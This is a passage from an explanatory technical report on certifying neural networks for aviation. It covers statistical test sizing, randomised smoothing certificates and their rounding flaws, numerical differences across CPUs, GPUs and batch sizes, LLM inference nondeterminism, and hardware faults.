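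Neuron coverage measures how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network, as the proportion of neurons activated at least once. The tools DeepXplore, DeepTest and Adapt search for inputs that activate neurons earlier tests left inactive. Coverage can guide a search for failures, but it is a weak criterion for deciding when to stop testing. In the two-neuron network from the previous section, the single input *x* = 1 activates both neurons and gives 100% coverage, but leaves negative inputs untested.

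### Measuring the change

For each test, the developer compares the inference model's output on the disturbed input with its output on the original. There are three common ways to summarise the results:

- the largest change
- a high percentile, such as the value that 99% of the changes stay below
- the rate of changed decisions, for a classifier

Suppose the estimate of runway offset may change by at most 0.7 metres, and in 10,000 tests the 99th percentile of the change is 0.4 metres and the largest change is 1.9 metres. The model passes if the limit applies to the 99th percentile, but fails if it applies to every test. The percentile may be suitable if a later filter averages the estimates over many frames, which would reduce the effect of an isolated jump. But up to 100 tests exceeded the percentile, and if they all came from consecutive frames of one hazy approach, the filter would not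 remove the error.

The largest change in a sample can be used to estimate an upper limit for a percentile of all changes, but not for the largest possible change. The largest of 299 independent changes has a 95% chance of exceeding the true 99th percentile, because the chance that all 299 fall below it is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. So if the largest is 0.6 metres, the developer can be 95% confident that at least 99% of changes under the tested conditions are 0.6 metres or less.

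The developer should record the correct answers as well, because a classifier's changed decisions include wrong answers that became right.

### How many tests are enough

The developer sets a limit for each test and counts a failure whenever the change exceeds it. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, the developer sets this chance to 5%:

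(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05  ⇒  p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The result is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

| Independent tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

At six images per second, 3 billion tests would take almost 16 years. Aviation authorities expect no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and at that speed the model processes 21,600 images an hour. Testing the model alone therefore can't show that this standard is met, and the applicant needs other protection, such as an independent monitor.

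A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. With 3,000 tests, the limit is about 1 in 630, and the developer would need about 4,700 tests with no more than one failure to bring it back to 1 in 1,000. The developer has to choose the number of tests in advance, since continuing until the result looks good makes the limit too optimistic. If they retrain the model to remove the failure, the earlier tests no longer count and they have to start again.

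The formula assumes that each test gives new information, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. Suppose a developer records 100 flights of 1,000 frames each and finds no failures. Counting each frame as a test, the formula gives a limit of 0.003%. But if the frames of one flight nearly always succeed or fail together, the developer has effectively run only 100 tests, and the limit is 3%.

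Most cases lie between these extremes. A common approximation from survey statistics divides the number of samples by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of samples in each group and ρ is the correlation between two samples in the same group. With 1,000 frames per flight and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is about 101. The 100,000 frames are then worth about 990 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 0.3%, or 100 times the original figure.

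If there were no failures, the developer cannot estimate the correlation between failures from the results, so the cautious choice is to count each flight as one independent sample. The same caution applies to noisy copies of an image. Testing 100 noisy versions of each of 10,000 images gives a million results but, counted this way, at most 10,000 independent samples, and fewer if many images show the same landing approach.

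The limit on the failure rate also applies only to the mix of conditions tested. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests, 30 of them at dusk. The overall limit is 1 in 1,000, but a model that fails 9% of the time at dusk would still have a 6% chance of passing all 30 dusk tests. If winter schedules later put 30% of landings at dusk, the overall failure rate could be 2.7%, or 27 times the limit.

Testing rare conditions more often helps, but the sample then no longer matches the mix of conditions in normal service. The executive summary of *MLEAP Final Report*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, describes a similar trade-off between representing the real distribution and covering rare cases. A developer can deal with the trade-off by calculating a limit for each condition and weighting the limits by how often the conditions occur. The weights are then part of the evidence, so the developer has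 to check them in service.

Some data are very scarce. For example, the consortium says the developer of a model that predicts equipment failures may have few recorded failures, because other safeguards prevented them.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses random tests to obtain a guarantee against every disturbance up to a certain size, including those an attacker might choose. It changes the classifier so that the system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

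If the original image moves slightly, the new cloud of noisy copies still overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote cannot change abruptly. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the answer is certain to stay the same for every change shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where *p* is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning answer and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For a share of 50%, Φ⁻¹ is 0 and there is no guarantee. For 84% it is about 1, and for 97.7% about 2. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values. *R* is the certified radius.

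Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so the developer estimates it. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) follows the usual practice of taking 100,000 noisy copies of an image and using a lower limit on *p* that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. Suppose σ is 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and 99,000 of the copies are classified as "7". The lower limit on *p* is about 0.989, Φ⁻¹ of that is 2.29, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.29, or about 0.57.

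For a small colour picture with 3,072 values, a change of length 0.57 could be a change of 0.57 in one value or of about 0.01 (less than 3/255) in every value. The added noise has a typical length of almost 14, about 24 times the radius. Most noisy copies keep their class, but the guarantee against every possible change covers only changes within the radius.

The method works with networks too large for exact verification, but it reduces accuracy. Voráček and Hein tested it on 500 images from the CIFAR-10 test set, with one 110-layer network trained for each noise level. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly with at least the stated radius.

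| σ | Correct | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 88.0% | 77.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 83.6% | 74.6% | 60.2% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 70.6% | 61.8% | 50.2% | 33.8% |
| 1 | 51.6% | 44.8% | 37.8% | 27.8% |

The zeros result from the number of samples. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit on *p* is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ, or 0.95 when σ = 0.25. Ten times as many copies would raise the radius only to about 1.09, so a larger radius requires more noise, which reduces accuracy.

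Each certificate took Voráček and Hein almost 10 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, during which a camera taking six images per second would capture 59 more. The developer could limit certification to testing, but the system in service would still have to use the majority vote, because the guarantee does not apply to the original network. Even with only 100 copies per image, the system would do 100 times the work of a single classification, and a vote that small might not always find the true majority.

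A certificate can be wrong. If each has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, up to ten of 10,000 could be false on average. Even a true certificate doesn't show that the model's answer is correct, and it covers only changes to one image within a certified radius. Fog or a rotation usually changes an image by far more than that radius.

### False certificates from rounding

The formula assumes exact arithmetic, and Voráček and Hein show that rounding can make a certificate badly wrong. Their simplest example is a classifier of a single number *x*, which answers 1 if

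(x − a) + a = x

and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic this is always true. On a computer, it is almost always true if *x* came from adding noise to *a*, but often false if *x* came from adding noise to a different number. The classifier can therefore detect which number the noise was added to, and it gives a different answer for a neighbouring number.

With *a* = 210/255 and σ = 0.5, practically all noisy copies of *a* are classified as 1, and the standard method certifies a radius of 1.26. The point 0 is inside that radius, at a distance of 0.82, but only 46% of its noisy copies are classified as 1, so the majority answer there is 0. Voráček and Hein extended the trick to images by building a classifier for two groups of CIFAR-10 classes. It had certificates of radius 3 for all of the first 1,000 test images, although each image had a counterexample within a distance of 1.

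The remedy is to round the noisy inputs to a fixed grid and draw these whole-number values directly, without floating-point addition. This requires a source of fair random bits. In the simple example, the certified radius falls to 0.6, which no longer includes the counterexample. The remedy adds only 0.05 seconds per CIFAR-10 image if the developer reuses the same noise for all images. On ordinary networks, the corrected results differed from the standard ones by at most 0.4 percentage points, so the flaw matters mainly when somebody has tampered with the model.

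Rounding inside the classifier is less of a problem, because the method uses only the classifier's observed outputs. The formula holds even if those outputs are random, provided that none depends on earlier inputs. The certificate includes the effects of the target platform if the developer runs the noisy copies through the inference model on that platform, but not if the developer runs them on the training computer.

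### What MLEAP tried

MLEAP ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU funding, according to EASA's (2024) closing slides. The consortium consisted of Airbus Protect, a risk-management subsidiary of Airbus; LNE, the French national metrology and testing laboratory; and Numalis, a software company specialising in formal analysis of AI. The final report states that it expresses the consortium's opinion and does not bind EASA, although EASA used early results to prepare Issue 02 of its concept paper.

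The project had three aviation use cases:

- **Air traffic control speech.** The model transcribes controllers' instructions. The target was a word error rate of at most 10% in spite of background noise, fast speech, and French and Chinese accents.
- **Aircraft inspection.** The model finds dents and lightning damage in photographs taken indoors and outdoors, with a target accuracy of 95%.
- **ACAS Xu.** The target for these collision-avoidance networks was to reproduce their lookup table completely.

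The first two fell well short of their targets. Airbus had trained its speech model on recordings from French airports only, and it performed worse on a wider range of accents. The inspection model had too little data for its size.

The consortium also calculated generalisation bounds, which are statistical limits on the gap between a model's average error on its training data and its average error on new data from the same distribution. They offer a guarantee about untested inputs, which is hard to get from tests, but they don't measure stability. The table gives the range of four such bounds, calculated after training.

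| Model | Parameters | Range of the four bounds |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 0.008 to 0.1 |
| Dent detection | 7 million | 15 to 4,642 |
| Speech recognition | 310 million | 7 to 16,425 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 7 or 15 provides no information. According to the consortium, useful bounds for the larger models would need more than a billion training examples. The bounds for ACAS Xu are small, but they limit only the average error in the scores. Two manoeuvres may have scores only 1% apart, and by the margin rule from the first section, errors of just over 0.5% in opposite directions can then change the advice.

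The consortium studied how much the crater detector depended on its training set of about 1,000 images. When trained on all the images, the model classified about 97% of them correctly. The team then removed growing portions of the training set and retrained the model. Accuracy changed by up to 20%, falling sharply when about 10% of the images were missing and recovering at about 12%. The images whose removal caused the fall mostly showed craters from directly above, while those whose removal caused the recovery showed them at about 30 degrees. Removing a single image from each class also sometimes caused large drops in accuracy.

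This experiment concerns the stability of the learning algorithm, but it also helps in designing perturbation tests. The model seemed to treat craters seen from the two angles as separate kinds, so a test set with few images from one angle could hide a weakness. The cause of the sudden changes is uncertain. The consortium mentions overfitting as a possible cause, and random starting weights can also change the results of retraining.

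The consortium chose mainly abstract interpretation, which includes the bound propagation described earlier, to assess the stability of trained models. It selected the tools ERAN, nnenum and Saimple, and modified ERAN to represent the crater detector's image defects. Numalis makes Saimple and edits the ISO/IEC 24029 series, so this selection was not an independent comparison of tools.

Galibert and colleagues rate both statistical and formal methods as suitable for assessing the stability of trained and inference models. Statistical methods are easier to set up, but they need carefully prepared data and can sample only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Formal methods avoid sampling, but mostly give only local results. Field trials and other empirical methods give less confidence, and the consortium would consider them for less critical applications. It recommends combining methods and checking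 performance again in the target environment after implementation. If performance dropped sharply, the developer would return to the design stage.

### Worst cases or expected noise

Developers disagree about whether to test with the disturbances they expect or with the most harmful ones they can find. The two approaches can give very different results. For example, if a model adds up 10,000 pixel values, half with a weight of +1 and half with −1, moving each value up or down by 1 at random typically changes the output by about 100. Moving every value in the most harmful direction changes it by 10,000. Ten billion random tests would probably not produce a change above 700.

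The case for testing with expected noise is that sensor noise is not deliberate, so it will practically never move 10,000 pixels all in the worst direction. A model that resists such a pattern may also be less accurate on ordinary images, as the smoothing results show. EASA's stability objectives concern ordinary sensor noise, not adversarial inputs. Expected noise also has a distribution, which the developer needs to state a failure rate. The consortium adds that checking every possible perturbation at once is the most general approach but can be hard to scale.

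Voráček and Hein argue for guarantees against the worst case because people exploit weaknesses. Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that seemed effective in earlier tests. A dishonest manufacturer could also design a model to do well on a known test set, much as some carmakers designed diesel cars to detect emissions tests. Testing with random noise would be unlikely to reveal either problem.

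Natural disturbances can also be much more harmful than random noise, because they affect many pixels together. In the example, if a shadow darkens 2,000 pixels by one unit each, and all of them have a weight of +1, the output changes by 2,000, which is 20 times the typical effect of noise. A test that disturbs each pixel independently would miss this effect. Even a developer who tests only expected disturbances therefore has to include shadows, glare and dirt as well as electronic noise.

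The choice between worst-case searches and random tests depends partly on who can influence the input. Anyone can put a sticker on a road sign, but few people can reach a pressure sensor inside an engine. Worst-case searches can be useful even without an attacker, because they find weaknesses faster than random tests. If a search finds a harmful pattern, the developer can add ordinary sensor noise to it and run the model again. If a little noise stops the pattern from working, it is unlikely to work through a real camera. Otherwise, it is worth testing physically.

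## How the same model gives different numbers on different hardware

The same model can give slightly different outputs for the same input on different machines. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) gives an example with a network that recognises clothing. The network labelled one picture "shirt" with a confidence of 0.98742348 on two Intel processors and 0.98742346 on an AMD processor. A second picture was on the boundary between two classes. The network labelled it "shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011 on the Intel processors, but "coat" on the AMD processor.

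Schlögl and colleagues call inference deterministic if the same model and input always produce the same output on one platform, and consistent if all platforms produce the same output. The clothing classifier could be deterministic on each processor and still be inconsistent.

### Where the differences arise

The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the terms, as the earlier example with 10⁸ showed, and the processor affects that order. Most modern processors have SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data") instructions, which work on several numbers at once. A processor that handles eight numbers at a time can add the 576 products of one unit in the LeNet variant by keeping eight running totals of 72 products each and combining them at the end. A processor that handles sixteen can keep sixteen totals of 36 products each, so it rounds at different points. Dividing the sum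 among several cores also changes the order, because each core produces its own partial sum.

GPUs divide sums among many more threads than CPUs do. With atomic addition, each thread adds its partial result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on timing and the rounded total can change from run to run. If the program instead stores the partial results and combines them in a fixed order, the sum repeats exactly on that GPU.

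A fused multiply-add, the single-rounding instruction described earlier, can also change a result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. With separate instructions, the computer rounds this to 1.02 before subtracting and gets 0. The fused instruction subtracts before it rounds and gets 0.0001. The fused result is more accurate, but it differs from the result on a device that uses separate instructions.

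Many Nvidia GPUs have tensor cores, which multiply and add small blocks of numbers in one step. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that tensor cores cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest number, and that their internal precision differs between generations. Nvidia doesn't officially document these details. The GPUs' ordinary fused multiply-add instructions follow the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic and give the same bits on every generation.

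Libraries can also compute a convolution by different formulas. The direct method multiplies each input by its weight and adds the products. Winograd algorithms combine inputs first, which saves multiplications. For inputs d₀, d₁ and d₂ and weights g₀, g₁ and g₂, a common version calculates

m₁ = (d₀ − d₂) · g₀

m₂ = (d₁ + d₂) · (g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2

m₃ = (d₂ − d₁) · (g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2

In exact arithmetic, m₁ + m₂ + m₃ equals d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂. The Winograd method saves multiplications by reusing m₂ and m₃ for the neighbouring output. With inputs 1.23, 0 and 100, weights 1, 0 and 0, and three decimal digits as before, the direct method gives 1.23. In the Winograd version, m₁ is 1.23 − 100, which rounds to −98.8, while m₂ and m₃ are 50 each, and the sum is 1.2. A third method, the fast Fourier transform (FFT), converts the data to frequencies and back, and rounds during both conversions.

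Functions such as exp and tanh are another source of variation, because libraries approximate them with polynomials or tables and may use different approximations. For e^0.1, the polynomial 1 + x + x²/2 gives 1.105, and adding the term x³/6 gives 1.10517. Real libraries are far more accurate than this, but their last digits can still differ. Results may differ even within a single library. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, notes that some CPU programs use one version of a function for part of an array and another for the rest. The two versions don't always agree in every bit, so a value's position in the array can affect its result.

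The number format determines how large these differences are. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. The common 16-bit format (FP16) has 11, and bfloat16, another 16-bit format, has 8 because it uses more of its bits to cover a wider range. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which the 32-bit format stores as about 1.00012004 and both 16-bit formats store as 1.

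A program may compute with less precision than its settings suggest. Cooper and colleagues report that recent Nvidia GPUs typically perform nominally 32-bit matrix multiplications in a format called TF32, which reduces the inputs to about the precision of the 16-bit format FP16. Developers can turn this off in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, but GPU code generated by the Triton compiler needs a separate setting.

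Batch size, the number of inputs that the device processes together, can also change the order of addition. A library may split each sum among several cores to keep them busy when there is only one image, but give each core whole sums when the batch is large. The result for one image can therefore depend on how many others the device processes with it.

### How large the rounding error can be

For a sum s of n products, *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) gives the classical worst-case bound as

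|ŝ − s| ≤ nu/(1 − nu) · (|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|)

where ŝ is the computed sum and u is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error of a single rounding. The bound covers every order of addition, but it requires nu to be less than 1 and every intermediate value to stay within the range of the format. For small nu, it is practically the same as the approximate bound used earlier to extend proofs to the device.

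This bound covers the case where all the errors point in the same direction, but in practice many of them cancel. If the errors behave like random numbers with an average of zero, the factor nu/(1 − nu) shrinks to about λ√n · u. A larger λ makes this estimate more likely to hold. For n = 1,000 and λ = 5, it holds with a probability of at least 99%.

| Format | u | Worst-case factor, n = 1,000 | Probabilistic factor, n = 1,000 |
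|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| bfloat16 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | No valid bound (nu = 3.9) | 0.88 |

If the absolute values of the 1,000 products add up to 100, the worst-case error is 0.006 in 32-bit arithmetic and 95 in 16-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16 the bound doesn't exist, and large errors can occur. If a program adds 1,000 ones in bfloat16, one at a time, the total stops growing at 256. The next number the format can represent is 258, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256.

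*Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) derives a similar estimate and finds it tighter than the worst-case bound for n above 80, even when the estimate is allowed to fail with a probability of only 10⁻¹⁶. But both probabilistic results depend on the errors averaging out. In the sum of ones they don't, because every addition after the total reaches 256 loses 1. Tensor cores that cut off digits are similarly biased, because each cut makes a sum of positive terms smaller. The probabilistic factor is a good guide to typical errors, but a safety argument that relies on it needs evidence that the device's errors average out.

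Many accelerators avoid the worst rows of the table by multiplying 16-bit numbers and adding the products in 32 bits. The product of two bfloat16 numbers has at most 16 significant bits, so it fits exactly in the 32-bit format. The factor for the sum is then close to 6 × 10⁻⁵, and rounding the total back to bfloat16 adds an error of at most about 0.4% of the result. This final rounding usually hides differences caused by the order of addition. Occasionally, two nearly equal totals fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, and the outputs differ by a whole bfloat16 step, which can be 0.8% of the value.

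The bound also helps interpret measured differences. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a row of 4,096 numbers by a matrix on a GPU, first by itself and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results differed by at most 1,669. The absolute values of the products in each sum add up to about 2 billion, so the difference is less than one millionth of that total. The worst-case bound allows an error of about 500,000 in each result.

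### Measurements across platforms

Schlögl and colleagues ran trained image classifiers in the TensorFlow framework on 75 platforms. For a fixed model and input, the platforms produced up to 26 different sets of scores. The 64 CPU platforms produced between 3 and 16 sets, depending on the model. The 11 GPU platforms produced between 8 and 10, and the scores were distinctive enough to identify the GPU.

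On CPUs, the differences depended on the processors' SIMD instructions. With two cores, Intel's Ice Lake processors gave different scores from its Skylake processors. This difference disappeared with four cores because each core's share of the work was too small to use Ice Lake's additional instructions. With 16 cores, all but the two oldest Intel designs gave the same scores. A developer who tests on a 16-core workstation may therefore miss a difference that appears on a two-core device.

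On GPUs, the differences came from the choice of convolution algorithm. Two Nvidia cards, a GTX 1650 and an RTX 2070, used the same algorithms for the first 15 convolutions of one network. For the last three, the GTX 1650 used Winograd and the RTX 2070 used ordinary matrix multiplication, and their outputs diverged.

Higher precision did not always reduce the number of different outputs. For one network on CPUs, 16-bit arithmetic gave three different outputs, 32-bit gave nine and 64-bit gave four. The 16-bit format rounded away many small differences, but unpredictably. AMD's Rome processors produced all three 16-bit outputs, depending on the number of cores. Schlögl and colleagues cite earlier work in which converting the model to fixed-point integers reportedly removed every difference.

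When Schlögl and colleagues replaced one layer's weights and inputs with random numbers, the platforms fell into the same groups as before. A developer can therefore use random data to test whether two platforms differ. Whether the difference matters depends on the decision margins for real inputs, as *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) points out for medical images. Schlögl and colleagues found that labels rarely changed for natural images, so comparing accuracy alone would probably have missed the differences.

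Other experiments found far more changed answers, but for a different reason. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues had five phones photograph the same pictures on a screen in a darkened room. They then ran one classifier with fixed weights on all the photographs. The answers differed between phones for 14% to 17% of the pictures, although accuracy was similar across phones, at 59% to 64%.

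Most of this came from the cameras and image processing. Saving the same photographs in different file formats changed whether the classifier's answer was correct for 9.7% of them, and developing the raw sensor data with two programs did so for 14.1%. To test the processors separately, Cidon and colleagues ran the classifier on identical stored images on five phones. Only 0.64% of the answers differed, apparently because two of the phones decoded JPEG files differently. With PNG files, which store every pixel exactly, no answers differed.

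The main result for the phones concerns stability, as defined here, because each phone gave the model a slightly different input. Changing the camera software in a car could change more of the model's answers than changing the processor. To measure numerical agreement, the developer has to give both models the same array of numbers, recorded after the image has been decoded and processed.

Published evidence is scarcer for embedded accelerators than for data-centre processors. *Scalpel* (2025), which tested deep-learning frameworks for cars, traced inconsistent outputs and invalid numbers to three causes: mismatched implementations, precision errors and randomness. The mismatches arose when a model came from another framework that used different parameters. Some precision errors came from flawed quantisation.

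Ordinary software faults also appear to outnumber pure rounding problems in language-model servers. *Ekka* (2026) analysed 70 reports of silent errors, in which the software kept running but produced worse or inconsistent output. Numerical precision accounted for about 19% of them, and the rest came from faults in the framework, the model's code or the low-level GPU programs. People only report problems they notice, so the sample probably omits many small rounding differences. Even so, a developer who finds a large disagreement should look for a conversion or software error before blaming floating-point arithmetic.

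The input can also differ without anyone noticing. Cooper and colleagues found up to 37.6% divergence between GPUs in a language model test that should have shown none. The model's software inserted the current date into each prompt, and the tests ran over two days, so the prompts differed.

### Differences between runs and rebuilt engines

Schlögl and colleagues saw no variation between runs on CPUs, but 39 of 99 outputs on GPUs varied because of how TensorFlow chose convolution algorithms. Before the first inference, it timed each available algorithm once and kept the fastest. When two were almost equally fast, a brief delay in memory could change which one it kept. In 33 runs on one Nvidia P100, TensorFlow chose six different sequences of algorithms, which produced four different outputs.

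Timing can also affect how a tool builds an inference engine, the compiled package that runs a model on a device. Some tools, such as Nvidia's TensorRT, time several implementations on the device and choose among them. Cooper and colleagues tested this kind of automatic tuning on nine sizes of matrix multiplication. Across three different GPUs, the tuning chose the same settings for only three of the nine sizes. When they repeated it on a single GPU, the choice changed for one of the nine. Two engines built from the same model on the same device may therefore add numbers in different orders. Building the engine once and installing that file on every device avoids this, as long as the devices have identical hardware and software.

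Software updates can have the same effect. *Mojo* (2026), a paper on computing for finance, warns that upgrading Nvidia's cuDNN library may silently change the default algorithm even though the developer's code stays the same.

GPUs can repeat results exactly if the developer controls these choices. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bitwise identical results when the hardware model, the software versions, the number format, the variant of each GPU program and the division of work among GPUs stayed the same. Adding other requests to the batch generally changed the output. An applicant can therefore reduce the variation that concerns EASA by fixing as many of these choices as the proprietary software allows.

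### Language models as the extreme case

In most image classifiers, a rounding difference affects only one answer. A large language model (LLM) writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and reads all its earlier tokens before choosing the next. One changed token therefore alters the input for every later step. If rounding changed one token in 10,000, an answer of 9,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of containing at least one changed token.

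Yuan and colleagues measured the effect with four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran each model in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. Each model always output the most probable token, so in exact arithmetic its 12 answers to a question would have been identical. The table shows how much the results varied on 30 problems from a mathematics competition for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model whose accuracy varied most.

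| Format | Standard deviation of accuracy | Average standard deviation of answer length |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 9.15 percentage points | 9,190 tokens |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 5.74 percentage points | 5,990 tokens |
| 32-bit | 0 | 0 |

Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a deviation of 9.15 points is almost three problems. On a larger set of 500 problems, over 90% of the answers diverged at some point in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. Answers were most prone to diverge where the leading candidates for the next word had similar probabilities. In one case, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, but in another configuration "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

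These models are larger than those in most safety-critical devices and run on different hardware, so the figures don't apply directly to such devices. But any system that feeds its output back into its next calculation could amplify a difference in the same way. An object tracker, for instance, uses its last position estimate to calculate the next. New camera images should normally correct a small difference, unless the difference makes the tracker follow another object.

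Yuan and colleagues attributed the variation partly to the order in which parallel threads finish. Thinking Machines Lab disputed this explanation. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits each time, and it pointed out that running a language model normally requires no atomic additions. It attributed the variation mainly to server load, which changes the batch size and therefore the order of addition.

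To test this, the company asked a model with 235 billion parameters the same question 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The company then replaced the GPU programs with batch-invariant ones, which add each request's numbers in the same order for any batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical.

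This experiment is strong evidence for the batch-size explanation on one server. Yuan and colleagues' data don't contradict it, because they compared different configurations instead of repeating the same one. Schlögl and colleagues had also ruled out races between threads in their own experiments. The designer of an embedded device can remove this source of variation by fixing the batch size, whereas a public server has to accept whatever requests arrive.

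### What deterministic execution costs

Using 32-bit arithmetic throughout makes differences rarer but doesn't guarantee identical results. According to Yuan and colleagues, it doubles memory use and running time compared with bfloat16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores weights in bfloat16 and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It used 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

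Batch-invariant programs are slower because they do not use the fastest method for each batch size. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests in its normal mode, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The company had done little to optimise the programs. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a larger slowdown on a server that handled mixed requests. When a single request needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower programs, and throughput fell by 56%.

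LLM-42 generates tokens quickly, then checks them against a deterministic calculation and rolls back if they differ. Rolling back could make an answer late, so this method suits a chat service better than a landing system. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to sizes that repeat, which allows faster programs for most operations. A device that always processes six camera images together already has a repeatable batch size, so it may be able to use these faster programs without padding.

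A setting labelled "deterministic" may address only some of the causes of differing results. *Vosti* (2026) tested the batch-invariant mode of vLLM and the deterministic mode of SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models. Both still produced different scores when the tests varied the batch size, how the server divided a prompt, and its reuse of earlier calculations. TensorFlow has an option that makes it use the first available convolution algorithm instead of the fastest. Schlögl and colleagues note that different GPUs support different algorithms, so two GPUs may give different results even with this option.

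Cooper and colleagues went further and made the main matrix calculations give identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPU. Their system, ReproFuse, uses only standard fused multiply-add instructions, performs no automatic tuning and combines partial sums in a fixed order. Its outputs were bit-for-bit identical on all three GPUs in all seven test cases, while LayerCast's were in none. Where two GPUs gave different results, 88% to 99% of the output values differed, although by at most about 5 millionths of the output's scale.

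ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, mainly because it reads the weights from memory in 16 bits. It does not use tensor cores for these calculations, which could make it slower than ordinary bfloat16 for large batches. The guarantee covers only the matrix multiplications with the model's weights, so other operations, such as normalisation, could still give different results on different GPUs.

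If a safety-critical device uses only one type of processor, making results identical across GPU generations may not be worth the effort. Making them repeatable on that processor usually is, because developers can then reproduce a failure exactly and need to run each test only once.

### Hardware faults

Rounding differences come from hardware that works correctly, whereas in a hardware fault the processor or memory does something its design doesn't allow. Radiation might flip a bit in memory, or a defective circuit might occasionally multiply wrongly. If no error message follows, engineers call the result silent data corruption.

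A single flipped bit can have an effect of almost any size. In the 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. No rounding-error bound covers such a large change, and a tolerance based on rounding does not account for how often bits flip. The developer needs separate evidence of fault tolerance, for example from error-correcting memory, redundant calculations and tests that deliberately inject faults.

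*Using Convolutional Neural Networks for fault analysis and alleviation in accelerator systems* (2021) describes a test that injected 16 errors into each run of YOLO, an object detector. About 70% of the results differed from the correct ones, and a standard measure of detection accuracy fell by 8.95%. In more than 1% of the runs, the system stopped completely, a failure that a comparison of outputs would not count.

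There are few measurements of how often silent faults occur in service. A personal blog post, tianpan.co's *silent data corruption meets stochastic software* (2026), relays figures from Meta's training of Llama 3 about two years earlier. In 54 days on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, Meta detected six incidents of silent data corruption, or about one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. That is almost 300 times the rate of one per billion hours that aviation authorities apply to catastrophic failures. The comparison is rough, because most corrupted values would not cause a catastrophe and aircraft use different hardware. Meta's count also excludes any corruption it failed to detect.

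Deterministic execution makes hardware faults easier to find. If a healthy device always produces the same bits for a stored test image, the system can run the model on that image at start-up and compare the output with the expected one. Any mismatch indicates a fault or an unintended software change. Without determinism, the comparison needs a tolerance, and a small corruption could go undetected. A start-up test can find only faults that are present at that moment and affect the output for the test image. Detecting a bit that flips during a landing requires continuous protection, such as a second processor that repeats each calculation.

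## Experiments comparing the trained model with its copy on the target

Rounding bounds limit how far two versions of a model can differ, but measuring the actual difference requires running both on the same inputs. In 2025, Valot and colleagues, engineers from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace research centre ONERA, did this for two helicopter models. They wanted to avoid both repeating the whole verification on the target platform and copying the training software bit by bit. They proposed semantics preservation instead, which allows the inference model's outputs to differ slightly from the trained model's as long as the inference model still meets every performance limit that the trained model met. The method is a research proposal for meeting EASA's implementation objectives and the draft standard ED-324, and EASA has not accepted it as a means of compliance.

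### Four levels of replication

Valot and colleagues define four levels of detail at which two versions of a model can match, and each level includes the ones before it.

| Level | What the two versions share | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical function | Number format |
| SL1 | Number format, and what happens when a value exceeds its range | Order of operations |
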